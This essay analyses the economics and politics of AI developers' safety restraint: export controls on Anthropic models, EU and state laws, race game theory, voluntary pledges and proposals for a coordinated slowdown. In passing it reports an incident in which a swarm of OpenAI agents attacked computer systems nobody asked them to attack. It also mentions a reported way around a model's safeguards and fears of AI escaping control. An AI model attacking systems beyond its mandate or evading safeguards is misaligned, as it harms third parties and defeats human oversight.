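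Restraint did not protect Anthropic for long. On June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5, the company received an export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In the statement that Thompson quotes, Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

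The cryptography rules of the 1990s let American companies sell strong encryption products freely at home, but the June directive closed the home market too, since an AI company rarely knows its users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check nationality.

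The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic later said officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Anthropic argued that bypasses this narrow are inevitable. White House officials suggested the company's leaders were being careless about a real security problem.

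The US government lifted the controls after about 18 days, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic brought Fable 5 back gradually. It could offer Mythos 5 only to American organizations at first, and said it would work with the government to extend access to its other domestic and foreign partners.

The direct cost is uncertain because customers could switch to Anthropic's other models. At the second quarter's average rate, the company's revenue over 18 days was about $2.3 billion, so each 1 percent lost because of the order came to about $23 million. Customers also learned that they could lose a model overnight, which may have cost the company more.

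The government issued the order in response to a suspected hole in the safeguards, not to punish restraint. But Anthropic's warnings probably made things worse, because anyone who believed what it had said about Mythos had reason to be alarmed by a way around Fable's safeguards. A developer that had never issued such a warning might have been able to treat the same report as routine.

Thompson asks why Anthropic would fight a government that was doing exactly what the company claimed to want. Part of the answer is that a firm that holds back its own product chooses the timing and terms, and the June order took those choices away from Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) goes further and describes the shutdown as part of "a crisis of its own making". That is too harsh. Anthropic had done more than anyone to persuade officials that such models were dangerous, but it didn't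 choose a directive that came without notice or detailed reasons.

### What Anthropic told investors

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, and lists possible nationalization among the political risks.

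Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't sue them later for hiding one. Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages, and a warning in it is weak evidence that something is likely. But business customers had been asking about the blacklisting since March, so this warning described losses that had already begun.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union openly favours AI developers that make voluntary safety commitments. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that sell general-purpose AI models there, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. Developers that sign the safety chapter promise to assess their models for severe risks, such as help with making biological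 weapons, and to report serious incidents.

Under the Commission's guidelines, officials will focus on whether firms that sign the code are following it. A firm that refuses has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act, and should expect more requests for information. The Commission may also take a firm's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

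OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

A rough calculation suggests that signing is worth more to larger companies. Meta had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, so its largest possible fine is about $6 billion. If a company that size had a 5 percent chance of the maximum fine, and signing would reduce the fine by a tenth, signing would be worth $30 million. On the same assumptions, it would be worth $150,000 to a developer with $1 billion in revenue, which might not cover the legal fees.

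It is too early to tell whether signers do better, because the Commission gained the power to fine these developers only a few months ago, in August 2026. There is some reason to expect that they will. The Commission has promised signers lighter enforcement in writing, and companies that volunteered for the 33/50 pollution program seem to have received it even without a promise.

The code mostly describes how to obey a law, so much of what the Commission is rewarding isn't restraint in the full sense. A developer that took more care than the code requires but refused to sign would still face more paperwork than one that signed and did the minimum. But if Meta is right that the code goes beyond the Act, the signers are giving something up, and lighter supervision is part of what they get in return.

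### California and New York write down existing practice

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

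The leading developers were already doing much of what the law required. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety plans in 2023, and Google followed in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such plans. The law therefore required little more of a firm that had kept its promise, but the firm could no longer quietly abandon its plan.

SB 53 makes the existing practice of having a safety plan a legal requirement but lets each company decide how strict its plan is. A developer can weaken its plan, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause training, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

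Anthropic endorsed the bill days before the legislature passed it. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European arrangements. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill.

New York's RAISE Act started out much stricter than the final law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result, though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a political group that campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores.

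In the pre-emption model, firms adopt voluntary measures so that nobody presses for a rule. The developers' voluntary plans did not prevent rules here, but they may have influenced how strict the rules were, because lawmakers in both states required roughly what the companies already did. The companies and their investors also lobbied hard, however, and lobbying alone could have produced the same outcome.

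### What a federal law would change

Lawyers also use "pre-emption" to mean a federal law overriding state laws, which is unrelated to firms volunteering to avoid a rule. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Only Congress or the courts could override those laws, because the president can't cancel them by order.

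If Congress overrides state AI laws, the effect on careful developers depends on what replaces them. Suppose ten states each pass a law that costs a developer $2 million a year to follow, and a single federal standard requiring developers to publish their safety plans would cost $5 million a year. Replacing the state laws with that standard would save the developer $15 million a year, and its rivals would still have to publish their plans. If Congress required nothing instead, the developer would save $20 million, but so would each rival, and any of them could drop its safety plan without breaking a law. Anthropic opposed the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws and asked for a federal transparency standard.

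### Do safety-minded firms want rules that favour them?

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of scaring people to win rules that would hurt start-ups. He was accusing it of raising rivals' costs, but SB 53 is a poor example of this strategy because its main duties don't apply to firms earning less than $500 million a year, which includes nearly every start-up. Anthropic's largest American competitors, OpenAI and Google, already had safety plans and can afford the paperwork as easily as Anthropic can.

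The charge is stronger for companies just above the threshold. If complying with the law costs $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but less than 0.01 percent for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. No customer will choose Claude because a smaller rival had to hire a compliance team, though the burden might slow that rival slightly.

Export controls on computer chips fit the charge better. Anthropic has long called for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, arguing that powerful AI would be dangerous if the Chinese government had it. The limits also make it harder for Chinese developers to build the cheap models that Thompson sees as the main threat to American companies' profits. Anthropic could fully believe its security argument and still gain from the rule, much as DuPont gained from a treaty that bound its foreign rivals.

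Supporting regulation has also had a political downside. In his leaked memo, Amodei told staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company supported AI regulation and had not supported Trump. Katsas rejected that explanation for the blacklisting, and Lin thought the company's public criticism was central to the decision. On either account, Anthropic's first year of backing such laws did not protect it in Washington, where officials had the most power to help or harm it.

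## The cost of holding back when rivals do not

An AI developer that holds back alone for safety reasons loses customers and any technical lead to rivals that carry on. This is one of the biggest drawbacks of restraint, and a law that bound every developer would remove it.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers are ready to launch competing models, and each can either launch now or spend six months on safety testing. The market will bring in $24 billion of profit, which they split equally if they launch at the same time. If one launches first, it gets $18 billion and the other gets $6 billion. Testing costs $1 billion.

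An untested model has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident. The public would blame the whole industry, so an accident would cost each developer $20 billion. Each untested model therefore costs each developer an expected $2 billion. The table shows the developers' profits in billions of dollars.

| | B tests | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 11, B 11 | A 3, B 16 |
| **A launches now** | A 16, B 3 | A 8, B 8 |

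Whatever B does, A earns $5 billion more by launching now. It gains $6 billion of the market and saves $1 billion on testing, while its own accident risk costs it only $2 billion. B faces the same choice, so both launch now and each earns $8 billion, although each would have earned $11 billion if both had tested.

In the break-even condition, the cost of delay (D) is $6 billion for a developer that waits alone and zero if its rival also waits. Chemical firms could free-ride on a reputation that other firms paid for, but a careless AI developer can also take customers from a careful one.

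Developers release new models every few months, so each could punish a rival for skipping tests by skipping them in the next round. Suppose two developers both test until one stops, after which neither tests again. The firm that stops first earns $16 billion in that round and $8 billion in each later round. It would have earned $11 billion every round if both had kept testing. Stopping leaves it worse off if it values a dollar of profit in the next round at more than 62.5 cents now.

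This arrangement works only if each developer can tell whether the other has really tested its model. Both must also expect the race to go on, because a developer that thinks its next model will give it a permanent lead has no later rounds to worry about.

### What a penalty changes

If launching an untested model always brought a penalty of more than $5 billion, testing would be the better choice for both firms. If only half of offenders were caught, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion. By comparison, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

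Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied penalties that apply only to firms that have promised to be careful. In their model, two teams race towards a large prize. A careful team pays a cost at every step and moves at speed 1. A careless team avoids that cost and moves at a faster speed, s, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has won.

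When p is above 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of careless teams relative to careful ones, both teams do better if both are careful. But teams that copy whatever has been most profitable end up careful only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If careless teams move 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When p is between them, the teams end up careless even though both would do better if both were careful.

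In Han and colleagues' main example, the prize is 10,000 and the race lasts 100 steps. With a 50 percent risk of disaster, two careful teams earn 51 per step each, and two careless teams earn 38.5 each. When a careless team races a careful one, the careless team earns 76.2 per step and the careful team earns 0.6.

Punishing every careless team can prevent this, but it also slows development where the risk is low. Han and colleagues instead let teams sign an agreement to be careful, and punish only those that sign and cheat. The signers that do well are careful when the other team also signs and rush when it doesn't. A team that refuses to sign therefore earns 38.5 against such a signer, rather than the 76.2 it would earn against a rival that was always careful. A team that signs and cheats falls behind the careful team if the punishment cuts its speed from 1.5 to 0.5.

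In the simulations, these agreements made teams more careful where care was worthwhile, without slowing the low-risk races. They worked whether the other team or an outside institution punished violations. When punishment was weak or expensive, some teams signed the agreements and then broke them.

The model includes only the teams' earnings, so carelessness looks acceptable whenever the risk to the teams is low enough. A real AI disaster could also harm people outside the race, and if they bear most of the damage, letting firms opt out of the agreement is much harder to defend.

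A rule can also help firms that are partners. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a company that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. In the simplest case, revenue equals the product's safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split revenue equally, the model maker raises safety to 0.25, the specialist then raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

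If a regulator requires the model maker to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, a third more than before. The firms couldn't get this result through a non-binding agreement, because once the model maker had reached 0.5, the specialist would do best to stop at 0.75. The model maker would then earn 0.125, less than it earned without any agreement.

Setting a weak standard for the specialist alone can make the product less safe. If the law requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, the model maker can leave all the safety work to the specialist. Safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the model maker earns 0.245, and the specialist earns almost nothing.

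Laufer and colleagues' result depends on customers paying for safety, so little follows from it about protecting people who aren't customers. It does give a reason a firm might sincerely ask to be regulated.

### Pledges without penalties

The safety pledges that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 carried no penalties for breaking them. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple in 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to prevent theft of the models' weights, the files that contain a trained model.

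Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple scored 13.3 percent.

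The highest-scoring pledge, at 92 percent, was to mark AI-made audio and images so people can recognize them, but many companies met it only because their models produced neither. All 16 companies published their models' abilities, which companies would do anyway to sell them. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

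A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its pledge, because it may have done the work without publishing it, and companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Some pledges were also vague, and the two people who scored each answer initially agreed only 76 percent of the time.

A high score doesn't prove that the pledge changed anything either. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 44.6 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the pledges better, which would make the gap another selection effect. The study didn't compare signatories with similar companies that hadn't signed.

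### The delays before ChatGPT

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 cost it little, because it had nothing to sell yet. Withholding the full version also achieved little in the last three months, because two computer scientists from Brown University had released their own copy in August. They had trained it with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

Google, which had more to lose by waiting, demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but didn't open it to the public. Its managers worried that wrong or offensive answers would damage the company's reputation. Caution was probably not the only reason, because a chatbot could also have drawn people away from Google's search advertisements.

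Two of LaMDA's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year and founded Character.AI, a chatbot start-up. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology and bring the pair back. Part of that sum was a cost of restraint, though Google might have lost them or wanted them back even if it had not held back.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February, and an advertisement for it contained a factual mistake. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. The loss is a poor measure of what waiting cost Google, because investors were reacting at least partly to its rushed, botched launch.

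Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022. It kept testing the chatbot instead of releasing it, partly because it feared starting a race, and opened it to customers in March 2023. By then, ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million users. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points.

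How much Anthropic lost by delaying Claude in 2022 depends on how Claude would have done if it had come first. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's in March 2026, which suggests that the first popular chatbot gained a lasting advantage with the public. But OpenAI was already much better known than Anthropic, and an early Claude might not have caught on as ChatGPT did. The delay seems to have done less lasting harm with business customers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) judged that Anthropic was winning the race by then.

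Anthropic's delay also didn't prevent the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, so the public got at most a short reprieve.

### What a month's delay costs now

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus states that model versions released in the previous six months brought in over 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue. Revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, so those versions earned about $13.4 billion, or $4.5 billion a month.

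That is the most Anthropic would have lost immediately by holding back all the new models for a month. The real loss would have been smaller, because many customers would have kept buying older models. Anthropic would also have saved the cost of running the new ones, or used the same computers to sell more use of the old ones.

But the loss from customers who leave for good could exceed $4.5 billion. A company that rebuilds its software around a rival's model may stay with the rival for years.

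| What customers do during a one-month delay | Lost revenue |
|---|---|
| All keep buying older models | $0 |
| Stop a fifth of their spending on new versions for the month | $0.9 billion |
| Stop all of their spending on new versions for the month | $4.5 billion |
| Move 5 percent of Anthropic's total revenue to a rival for three years | $10 billion |

Even the largest of these losses is small compared with the value of the company. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). At that valuation, a delay that costs $10 billion would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a ruinous disaster by 0.67 percentage points.

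That calculation leaves out the effect on the company's lead. Investors paid so much partly because they expected Anthropic to stay at or near the front. OpenAI's best model was only one index point behind in August, so a delay of a month or two could easily have put OpenAI ahead. If losing the lead cut Anthropic's value by 5 percent, shareholders would lose $75 billion, and the delay would have to cut the chance of ruin by 5 percentage points to make up for it. For a leading developer, the cost of delay depends much more on its future position than on the revenue it loses in the meantime.

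A developer can recover part of the cost by selling a restricted model to selected customers first, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The company promised not to train or release models that needed stronger safeguards until those safeguards were ready, even if that meant pausing. The promise didn't depend on what rivals did, so in the two-firm table Anthropic was committing itself to test even if the other firm launched.

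The company loosened several of the rules over the next two years. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes these changes:

- In October 2024 it lengthened the time between full safety assessments from three months to six. It explained that the shorter schedule had made teams run tests when they should have been improving them.
- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level of danger by the time it had models at the current level.
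- In May 2025 it decided that its security standard for dangerous models need not protect against sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes, and some may have been right. It also added new rules, including a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research. But a company that can rewrite its promise when keeping it becomes inconvenient has not made anything like the binding commitment in Han and colleagues' model.

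The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic replaced the unconditional promise in version 3 of its policy. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It cites a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

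The new policy promises delays in two situations:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

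"Highly capable" here means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has helped double the rate of AI progress. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to try to match it but does not promise a delay.

This leaves out the most dangerous situation, a close race against careless rivals. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, but doesn't promise to. The race model explains why. In the table, A earns only $3 billion if it is the only one to test. By the estimate above, a six-month pause could cost Anthropic up to $27 billion in immediate revenue, not counting customers who leave for good.

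Anthropic's conditional promise resembles the successful strategy in Han and colleagues' simulations, where a team is careful if the other team is. But signers in the simulations face a penalty for cheating, and each can see what the other did. Anthropic decides for itself whether its conditions apply, and says it will often lack the information to know.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, objects in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that loosening commitments creates a vicious cycle, because looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a further reason to loosen them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used in marketing. She also thinks the company's policy had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm chatbots do now.

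The vicious cycle is the stronger criticism, because Anthropic's own strategy assumes that companies copy each other. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. If competitors copy Anthropic's good practices, they may well copy its retreats too, though they may also have retreated for their own reasons. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) covered a report that described such retreats across the industry, including by companies that had once broadly prohibited military work and now sought it.

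### Calls to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the leading companies were asking for a way to slow down together. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). In a July statement called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

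OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, writing that no company had solved the problem of controlling its models well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common (Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he said the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. Losing staff for this reason is a disadvantage of racing that the two-firm table omits, though one resignation can't show how large it is.

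Amodei published his own plan that September in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had two reasons for urgency. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and in a recent incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan has three steps:

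1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. This part of the plan sets Anthropic back the least, because it doesn't by itself delay any model. But it could make the rest possible, since developers can't hold each other to an agreement without a way to detect cheating. In November Amodei reported that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still opposed stopping development altogether, which he called infeasible and undesirable.

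Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who now runs xAI as part of SpaceX, responded favourably to the September plan, according to Karpf. Gibson (2026) also reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the call was gaining support. But agreeing in public requires little sacrifice, and the race model predicts that developers will support a joint slowdown even if none of them would slow down alone.

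Karpf agrees that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic, which proposed the slowdown, was in front and preparing to sell shares. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its lead, so it stood to gain from the agreement even if Amodei was sincere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

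In November the Center for AI Safety organized a harsher attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. It also says the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges", lobbied for self-serving regulation, and is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24, including the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The signatories didn't all want the same thing. They included Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development, as Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

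The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but "quietly" is unfair because the company published the changes and its main reasons. It is also right that Anthropic is racing, but that doesn't settle whether the company should have stopped. Stopping alone might have achieved little if the other developers would have carried on regardless. But if Anthropic's example strongly influences them, as Amodei believes, its decision to keep racing does more harm than the two-firm table implies.

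Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the criticism. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement on November 18, and the next day Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record. Investors might have paid more without the dispute, but a single sale isn't enough to tell. The money also makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that it can't afford to pause.

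### Why competitors can't simply agree

Even if the leading developers trusted one another, an agreement to slow down could break American antitrust law. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, explains that courts usually treat an agreement between competitors not to make a product as illegal without weighing its benefits.

Citing safety does not automatically excuse an agreement between competitors under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would tempt engineers to do worse work and endanger the public, which is very close to the argument that competition makes AI developers cut corners on safety. The court rejected the society's argument, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main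 US antitrust law.

O'Keefe suggests a possible way around this. Courts have sometimes been more lenient towards the ethical rules of professions, weighing a rule's benefits against its harm to competition. To qualify, a rule would have to come from a professional body, correct a market failure such as customers' inability to judge quality, and not directly control prices or output. A society of AI engineers might therefore be able to forbid its members to build unsafe AI, much as medical associations forbid unscientific treatments. O'Keefe claims only that this argument is plausible.

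To make an agreement lawful, the benefit also has to go to customers. Keeping a bank from buying an unreliable model might count, but preventing a pandemic among people who never bought the model would not. That rules out the main reason for slowing AI down as a legal justification. A limit on how fast companies may improve their models would probably be harder to defend than a ban on unsafe models, because it looks more like a limit on output.

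A company can still announce that it will hold back if others do, as Anthropic has, and each company can then decide for itself. Companies can also share some safety research and accept the same outside evaluators. Agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI is legally riskier. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and needs government support. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't plan to challenge an agreement, but customers and state governments could still sue.

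Congress could exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law, which would let developers promise each other to slow down but wouldn't make them keep the promise. A law that set the limit itself would avoid the antitrust problem and could include penalties large enough to deter violations, but it would bind only the developers that American law can reach.
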